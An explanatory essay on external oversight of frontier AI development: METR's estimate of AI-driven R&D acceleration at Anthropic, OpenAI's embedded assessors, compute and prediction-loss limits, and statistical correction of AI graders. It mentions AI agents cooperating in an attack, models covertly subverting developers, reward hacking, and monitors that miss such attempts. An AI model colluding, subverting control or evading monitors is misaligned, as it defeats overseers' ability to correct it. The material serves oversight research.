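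METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. By its main measure, an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

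Even eleven weeks of deep access therefore produced only a proxy metric. The index covers only well-specified tasks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the result may not apply to more complex work. AP (2026) omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

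METR's access to internal data was more useful for explaining the acceleration than for measuring it. The data made METR confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, a claim outsiders could not have checked. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts with the same evidence might have reached a different figure, and outsiders can't tell how different.

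Small differences matter here because Anthropic's own account depended on a single number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

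METR's later estimates don't show whether the true factor is above or below 2. If AI is responsible for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, it has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.4. These figures also measure progress on benchmarks, which may rise faster or more slowly than the pace of research. A reader of the public version would have learned only that the factor was below 2, not how close to 2 or how uncertain the estimate was.

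### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced a similar programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. The table shows the four organisations and their assignments. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results, and reward hacking means earning the reward by cheating.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers |
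| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitors to follow | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | How training runs are going and whether they produce aligned models | The models' internal values |

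According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that they will assess:

1. Training gave models no incentive for subversion (attempts by a model to undermine the company's control).
2. Models do not resort to subversion even when strong tests and red-teamers try to provoke it.
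3. No model has tried it while working inside the company.
4. If a model did plan subversion, its reasoning would give it away.

Only the second claim is close to what an outside tester could examine through an API. One clear counterexample would refute any of the first three, but no number of searches that found nothing would prove them. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose OpenAI's monitors catch half of all attempts at subversion, and models have made three attempts. The chance that the monitors missed all three is 0.5³, or one in eight, so clean logs would be weak evidence that nothing had happened. Clean logs would be stronger evidence only if Apollo could show that the monitors rarely miss an attempt.

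OpenAI wants assessors to work with "safety claims", which are specific assertions about a model that evidence can test. A "safety case" combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. In September, OpenAI published a document on its priorities. *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises it. Specific claims make an assessment easier to check than a general verdict of "safe", but an assessor who works through a list of them may overlook a danger that none of them covers.

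### Redactions and statements by staff

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. This protects the findings better than METR's agreement for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Apollo's evidence is less protected than its conclusions, as was also the case for assessors at Anthropic.

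Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation, but it depends on the company's word, unlike the attestation from a secure enclave.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if the logs showed it or if OpenAI confirmed it. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that if OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule guards against errors, since one employee may misunderstand another team's system. It also excludes information that leaves no written trace, such as an engineer's impression that managers discouraged a check.

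Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee who wants to raise a concern privately might still stay silent.

Transluce's terms are the most fully documented. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December, for which OpenAI must approve each team member. Transluce can request more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

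Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee will receive the full report, but Transluce can publish results only for released models. Yet the use of unreleased models inside the company is one of the main reasons for embedding assessors.

### The promise of employee-level access

These terms are narrower than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

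NPR quotes several critics. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and the company later fired him. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible and the programme worthwhile, especially since OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it does not meet the pledge.

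METR did not have the same access as an employee at Anthropic either. Lorica notes that it lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's assessment began a month before Altman's promise, so it may not show how Anthropic will carry out its own pledge.

### Whether assessors need to be inside

Two groups have argued in detail for embedding assessors in AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and seven colleagues, argues that embedding allows deeper and more flexible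 assessments while keeping sensitive material under stronger security controls.

The Hugging Face investigation supports part of this case. Testing one agent at a time through an API could not have revealed cooperation among 1,200 agents. But the investigators arrived after the attack and made their discoveries by reading records, which suggests that access to records may matter more than a permanent presence. Assessors already inside might have noticed the problem earlier, but the July attack can't show whether they would have.

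GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's first phase is more limited, giving Transluce six weeks and Apollo four months. Apollo argued in September that meaningful testing required "employee-equivalent access", but in November it accepted "scoped rules of access". The company has the stronger position in negotiations because an assessor learns more from limited access than from refusing the terms.

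*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states a common objection in its title and considers how to make the results of such access useful. At Anthropic, METR saw a great deal of evidence, but readers mostly have to rely on METR's judgement of it. METR took no payment, gave a wide range of estimates and disagreed with Anthropic on a point that mattered to the company. These facts give readers some reason to trust METR, but they don't let anyone else test its conclusion.

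Working inside a company can also weaken an assessor's independence. METR has acknowledged adjusting what it published to preserve its relationships with companies. Refusing payment does not remove that pressure, because the company still controls access. Goodfire is in a more awkward position because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

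A company can host only a handful of assessment teams because each needs security screening, equipment, workspace and engineers' time. Anyone can repeat a test on a public model, but repeating an embedded assessment requires admission by the company. Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of transparency, and it supports wider access for other researchers.

### How the agreed scope selects the findings

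In a test through an API, the auditor often chooses a proxy metric because it is cheap. In an embedded assessment, the company and the assessor can agree on the proxy in the contract, before the work begins. METR will set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run. Suppose a company has completed ten runs, and a model learned to deceive in one of them. If each run is equally likely to be that one, an assessor confined to a single run has a 90% chance of missing it. Picking the largest run may improve the odds, since it is likely to produce the most capable models, but it still leaves nine runs unexamined.

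The exclusions are also unlikely to be random. Companies have the most reason to withhold what is commercially valuable or embarrassing, such as training methods, unreleased models and their own decisions. If problems are more common in those areas, an assessment of everything else will make the company look safer than it is. This is a bias in the same sense as a benchmark's, and more weeks on site under the same terms would not remove it.

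An outside standard could reduce this bias by fixing part of the scope before negotiations start. GovAI proposes that assessments cover at least monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict them, and model alignment. The announced assignments at OpenAI clearly cover monitoring and alignment. None is mainly about security controls and permissions, which failed to keep 1,200 agents apart in July. However, Constantin reports that OpenAI asked in its September document for realistic tests of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes.

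## Training compute and prediction loss as limits on AI development

An embedded assessment takes weeks and covers one company. A law that applies to every developer, or an agreement between rivals to stop at the same point, needs a number that is available sooner and can be compared across developers. Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed also using prediction loss, a model's average error in guessing the next piece of text. Neither number directly measures how much harm a model could do, which is what lawmakers and developers want to know.

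### Why laws count operations

A developer chooses a model's size and the amount of training text before training begins, so it knows roughly how many operations the work will take. A regulator can therefore impose duties before a dangerous model exists, whereas a test of dangerous abilities needs a model to test. The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. To predict one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 operations. Calculating how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about 4 more, for a total of 6. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for them N counts only that part.

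Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer then has extra duties. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, applies above 10^26 operations. Training the model in the example took well over the European threshold but only about a third of the Californian one.

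Outsiders who know neither N nor D can estimate training compute from the hardware. For example, 16,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at an average of 40% of that speed, do about 3.6 × 10^25 operations in 65 days. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the guesses about chips, speed and time. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train Claude.

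### What an operation count leaves out

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's statement, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, and that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss quite capable models. He also said that reliance on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

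Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the developer in the example became four times as efficient, it would need only 0.9 × 10^25 operations, which is below even the European threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. If efficiency triples every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about two years of progress. Legislators would then have to lower it again, and it would start to cover smaller developers whose less efficient models are harmless.

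The formula also leaves out training that comes after pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Legislators can count these later operations too, as California's law does, but later training can change a model greatly with few operations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from them, which takes about 6 more. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote and learned from a trillion tokens, this would add 3.2 × 10^24 operations, or 9% of the pretraining total. That could turn a model that answers questions into one that works through hard problems. No count of training operations includes the tokens that a user later uses on a task, and using more of them greatly extended what models could do in AISI's cyber tests.

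McCandlish's disclosure matters even more for international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post, points out that the 10^26 figure includes later training. Its example is Plan A, a proposal under which developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. That reasoning fails if small clusters are enough to train a frontier model. A reply to the post notes that McCandlish said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

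### How rivals could check each other's compute

Companies keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and rivals have little reason to trust each other's declarations. A system for checking them could work as follows:

1. Each side declares its data centres, and inspectors count the chips.
2. Inspectors attach recorders to the cables between groups of chips. The recordings stay encrypted on the owner's premises, but the owner gives the rival their hashes, so it can't alter them later.
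3. The owner declares what the chips did in each period, such as training a certain model or answering customers. It keeps the data and weights that someone would need to repeat the work.
4. The rival picks some periods at random. A cluster that both sides trust repeats the declared calculation and compares the results with the recorded traffic.
5. If the difference is larger than rounding error could explain, the two sides investigate.

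The amount of traffic between chips can help show what they are being used for, even without a re-run. When thousands of chips train one model, they have to exchange adjustments to all its parameters repeatedly. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of adjustments for a 400-billion-parameter model is 800 gigabytes. Chips that are answering customers mainly need to communicate within the small group that holds one copy of the model, so heavy traffic between groups would be suspicious if the owner had declared that the chips were serving customers.

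Random re-runs are most likely to detect a hidden training run when it is large. If the hidden run uses a share f of all chip time, the chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − f)^n. A hypothetical company with 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year.

| Hidden training run | Share of a year's chip time | Checks for a 95% chance of catching it | Chips that could do it in a year elsewhere |
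|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 7.9% | 37 | 7,900 |
| 10^25 operations | 0.79% | 377 | 790 |

Even 377 checks could be affordable if each repeated only a short period. Undeclared chips are harder to detect, because sampling the declared ones will never reveal them. Fewer than 800 chips could do 10^25 operations in a year, and a site of that size is much easier to hide than one with 7,900 chips. Efficiency gains therefore weaken a compute limit both by letting a capable model stay below it and by making it easier to break unnoticed.

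A successful re-run confirms that the declared calculation took place, but it doesn't show what the resulting model can do, since two training runs with the same number of operations can produce a weak model and a strong one. It also can't show how a model's outputs were used afterwards. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning may go into generating answers, which looks much like serving customers, and a developer could use a large model's answers to train a smaller one at another site. The smaller model's operation count would leave out the operations used to train the large one.

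Re-running the work also requires the owner to put its weights and training data, its most valuable secrets, on the trusted cluster. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle avoid this, but producing them takes far more computation than the work they verify.

### OpenAI's proposal to use prediction loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should therefore compare how well their models predict text.

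Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. An evaluator gives the model the beginning of a text and looks up the probability it assigned to the token that really comes next. After repeating this for all n tokens, the evaluator averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or simply loss, would be 0 for a perfect predictor. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. The table gives the values in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and converts each to the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

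| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Unnamed model that began to produce major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has privately tracked prediction loss since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has measured this loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data.

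Models with slightly different scores can differ greatly in ability. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%. He was extrapolating, and the essay's history gives some reason for caution. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

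Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One example of such a milestone, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers would also agree on common tests and on ways to check each other's safety claims. In the essay, Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

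A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on compute because a developer can't get under it just by training the same model more efficiently. If the developer finds a way to use a quarter of the operations, compute falls but loss stays the same. Loss can also be measured during pretraining, when it falls gradually, so a developer could stop when it reached the limit. Measuring it doesn't depend on prompts or tools, which removes one source of the weak elicitation that biases tests of ability. Unlike a benchmark, it doesn't become too easy for stronger models.

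Prediction loss has a floor because some details of a text, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable, are partly arbitrary, and no model could predict them all. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where the floor is. He lists three other weaknesses: losses are hard to compare between companies, they are remote from tests that a company can act on, and they leave out progress after pretraining.

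### Models with equal losses and unequal abilities

Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is mainly about progress after pretraining. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in it on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning.

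*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

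GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss tends to guarantee a minimum level of ability but does not limit how capable a model can be.

Anthropic's index is itself a private measurement. It relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation that created the original index. But the public index supports the same conclusion. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Someone tracking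 only the loss would have missed most of that acceleration because, as Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap on loss would leave untouched. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He calculated the loss of each one's base model (the model after pretraining alone) on text from after all the models' training data ended. Then he fitted a straight-line formula that predicts a model's capability score from its loss and its release date:

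score = a + b × loss + c × date

The annual improvement among models with the same loss, c, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of that progress (interval 35% to 75%) occurred at a fixed loss.

If the result holds for closed models, a cap on loss would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov treats this as the largest effect a cap could have, since developers under a cap would presumably move staff and chips to later training. His models cover only 18 months, during which developers were free to improve both stages, so they can't show how large that shift would be.

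The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan's warning that this shift to scaling up reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can encourage reward hacking, so a cap on pretraining might produce smaller models that are more likely to cheat. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that developers could use the time to find better training methods.

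In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also expect unused improvements to accumulate. If someone leaked them or a company broke the agreement, progress could quickly return to near its old path. They even consider it plausible that later training alone would be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the proposal because a delay would give more time and an agreed standard could later cover more than pretraining. Their disagreement with Kaplan is fairly narrow, since he also wants shared limits but puts more weight on the risk that limiting one stage will make the other worse.

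### Losses from different companies

A limit on prediction loss that applies to every company requires a common scale. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan notes that each company measures loss on its own codebase, so the numbers are not comparable. One company's code may be more repetitive than another's and so easier to predict. He thinks outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves.

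Loss per token would be hard to compare even if both companies used the same text, because each divides text into tokens in its own way. A longer token is usually harder to guess, but the model has fewer of them to guess. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes this difference:

bits per byte = (tokens × loss per token) / (bytes × ln 2)

The ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits. Suppose two models read the same text of 1,000 bytes:

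| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 0.90 | 225 | 0.325 |
| Model B | 200 | 1.00 | 200 | 0.289 |

Model B predicts the text better, although its score per token is worse. A limit of 0.95 per token would stop A and let B continue. The difference in tokens also affects the shapes of the curves, since the same improvement in predicting this text looks 25% larger with B's tokens than with A's.

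The problem may also affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method made 5% fewer tokens from the same code, a model that predicted as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. The change could then have hidden real progress in part of the curve's flat stretch. The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned the curve's shape because newer models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov's results ease this concern, because they hardly changed when he replaced code with web pages or miscellaneous text. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small.

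Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared dataset for all the companies. Ivanov's calculation shows that the method works, at least for models whose weights anyone can download. For a closed model, someone inside the company, perhaps an embedded assessor, would have to run the base model on the dataset. The text in the dataset would also have to be new and secret. If a model had trained on it, the model would predict it too well and seem closer to the limit than it was.

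### Raising the loss on purpose

Companies normally want their models to score well. A limit on loss gives them a reason to make a model score badly, which is easier. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any test that contains a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

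An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a milder handicap could look like an ordinary result. Suppose one symbol makes up 1% of the test tokens, and the developer trains its model to always give that symbol a probability of one in a million. Each appearance then has a loss of 13.8. If the model's loss would otherwise be 0.76 on every token, its average rises to 0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 13.8, or about 0.89. The model would look only slightly better than GPT-4, and a little more training could undo the handicap.

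An auditor could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training the model briefly to see whether its loss suddenly improves. This requires the model's weights and skilled staff, so verifying a loss takes much more work than calculating it. It may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating, because a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to divide text in an unusual way, and either could raise the loss. According to oaoage, a Japanese news site, Kaplan also warns that the mixture of training data and the format of the test can change the measured loss.

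### Compute, loss and capability tests compared

| | Training compute | Prediction loss | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | Resources that went into training | How well the pretrained model predicts a particular text | What the finished model does on particular tasks |
| When it is known | Before training | During pretraining | After training |
| Who can check it | Inspectors with access to the declared chips and their network records | Anyone with the base model's probabilities and the same text | Anyone, for a released model; otherwise those the developer admits |
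| How a developer can stay under a limit | Use better algorithms, hide chips, or train on a larger model's answers | Move effort to later training, or add a handicap that is easy to remove | Do too little elicitation, or train the model to fail the test |

Capability tests come closest to measuring the target property, but they are the hardest to keep accurate. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

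Kaplan nevertheless wants any limit to include a capability score. He would add direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outsiders inside each company to verify the results for models that the public can't use. These measures cover much more of the danger than loss does, but they take far more work to verify. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks and still had a wide range.

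A rule could also combine measures and apply when a model crosses any of the limits. With a loss limit of 0.89 and a capability limit of 140 on Anthropic's scale, GPT-4.5 would have crossed the first, o1 and o3 the second, and GPT-4o neither. A developer would then have to stay within both limits to avoid the rule. This would cause more false alarms, because an error in either measurement could stop a model that poses little danger. The rule could still use training compute to determine which developers have to report the other measurements, because a rough number is good enough for that.

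A time limit is simpler to specify than any of these. Faisal describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company would wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have also announced delays. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and according to Faisal, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November. Anyone can count the days, but to confirm that a company has stopped, an outsider would need to know how it used its chips during that time.

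## Correcting a cheap metric and reporting what it leaves out

Benchmark scores, prediction losses and AI graders' verdicts have an unknown bias, the b in the simple model of bias and budget. An auditor who can pay for a few hundred costly measurements can estimate b and remove it from the cheap result. Survey statisticians have long made such corrections. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended them to predictions from any machine-learning system, and evaluators have begun to use the method on AI graders.

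### How the correction works

An auditor wants to know what share of a model's transcripts contain something harmful. An AI grader reads a large random sample of N transcripts. Experts read a separate random sample of n, and the AI grader reads those as well. Each verdict is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimate is

corrected rate = (AI average on the large sample) + (average of expert verdict − AI verdict on the small sample)

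The AI grader's average has the same expected value in both samples, so the two AI terms cancel on average and leave the experts' rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the grader is. Its variance is

variance = σ_d²/n + σ_f²/N

where σ_d² is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts on the same transcript, and σ_f² is the variance of the AI verdicts. The second term is tiny when N is large. The first is small when the grader usually agrees with the experts, because most of the differences are then zero.

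Suppose the grader flags 12% of 10,000 transcripts. On 200 others, experts find 12 harmful transcripts that it missed and 2 that it flagged wrongly. The average difference is (12 − 2)/200, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 17%. The margin of error at 95% confidence follows from the variance:

σ_d² = 14/200 − 0.05² = 0.0675

σ_f² = 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056

margin = 1.96 × √(0.0675/200 + 0.1056/10,000) ≈ 0.037

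The table compares this with using either set of verdicts alone, assuming that the grader also flags 12% of the experts' 200.

| Verdicts used | Estimated rate | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI grader alone, 10,000 transcripts | 12% | 0.6 |
| Experts alone, 200 transcripts | 17% | 5.2 |
| Both, with the correction | 17% | 3.7 |

Using the AI grader alone gives the narrowest margin of error, but the rate it produces is wrong. Experts working alone would have to read about 405 transcripts, rather than 200, to reach a margin of 3.7 points, so adding the AI grader's verdicts saves about half of their work. Even a million AI-graded transcripts would only narrow the margin to 3.6 points, while doubling the experts' sample to 400 would narrow it to 2.6.

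The same formula shows how to divide a fixed budget. If an expert verdict costs c and an AI verdict costs c′, the most precise split is

N/n = (σ_f/σ_d) × √(c/c′)

At $50 per expert verdict and 5 cents per AI grader verdict, that means about 40 AI verdicts for each expert one, close to the 50 in the example.

### Poor graders and measured gains

A bad enough grader makes the original method worse than ignoring the grader. If the grader had missed 25 harmful transcripts and wrongly flagged 15, the corrected rate would again be 17%, but the margin would be 6.2 points, wider than the 5.2 points from using the experts alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying every AI verdict by a number λ, estimated from the data. Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and λ = 0 uses only the experts. The best value is about 0.83 for the good grader, which narrows the margin slightly to 3.6 points,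 and about 0.23 for the bad one, which gives a margin of 5.1 points.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, with a suitable λ, the variance is never higher than it would be with the experts' sample alone. An auditor can then judge a grader by how much expert work it saves. In these examples, the good grader reduces the variance as much as about 220 extra expert verdicts would, and the bad one as much as about 8, even though both flag 12% of transcripts.

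Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared prediction-powered inference with the Rogan–Gladen correction, an older method that medical researchers use for imperfect diagnostic tests. The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates how often the grader catches harmful cases and how often it passes harmless ones, then solves for the true rate. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance in large samples. In their simulations it also had less bias and more efficient confidence intervals, and a refined version did better still. By their formulas, the older correction would give a margin of 4.9 points in the worked example, which is only a small part of the gain from prediction-powered inference.

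*PRECISE* (2026) and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) apply the method to rankings. The gain depends on how closely the grader and the experts agree on each task, so a gain in one evaluation doesn't carry over to another.

### When the correction fails

The transcripts that experts read have to be a random sample of the same population as the rest. Experts can easily break this rule by accident if they skip long transcripts because those take longest to read. If half of all transcripts are long, and the grader misses harm in 2% of the short ones and 10% of the long ones, experts who read only short transcripts would add 2 points to the rate when they should add 6. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the two populations differ, but the auditor then needs to know how they differ. Conversations that people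 refuse to share are a harder case, because the experts never see any of them.

The grader must also be independent of the experts' sample. An auditor who rewrites the grader's instructions until it agrees with the experts on 200 transcripts needs another 200 expert-graded transcripts to measure the grader's bias.

The method also fails for rare harms, though less obviously. If the grader flags 0.1% of 10,000 transcripts and the experts agree with it on all 200 they read, the formula gives a margin of only 0.06 percentage points. But by the rule of three, zero disagreements in 200 readings are consistent with the grader missing harm in up to 1.5% of transcripts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates a rate of harm below which no benchmark of feasible size can meet a set standard of evidence for safety. Kaur examined eight evaluation suites and found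 that current ones were large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Even a perfect correction only gives the result that the expensive metric would have given, and that metric may itself be a proxy. Doctors who read a chatbot's transcripts can judge its advice, but they don't observe what the patient does next. The correction also needs results from both metrics on the same cases. An expert and an AI grader can score the same transcript, but a written biology question has no matching case in a laboratory trial. The natural way to compare the written test with the trial is model by model, so an auditor who has paid for one trial has only one data point.

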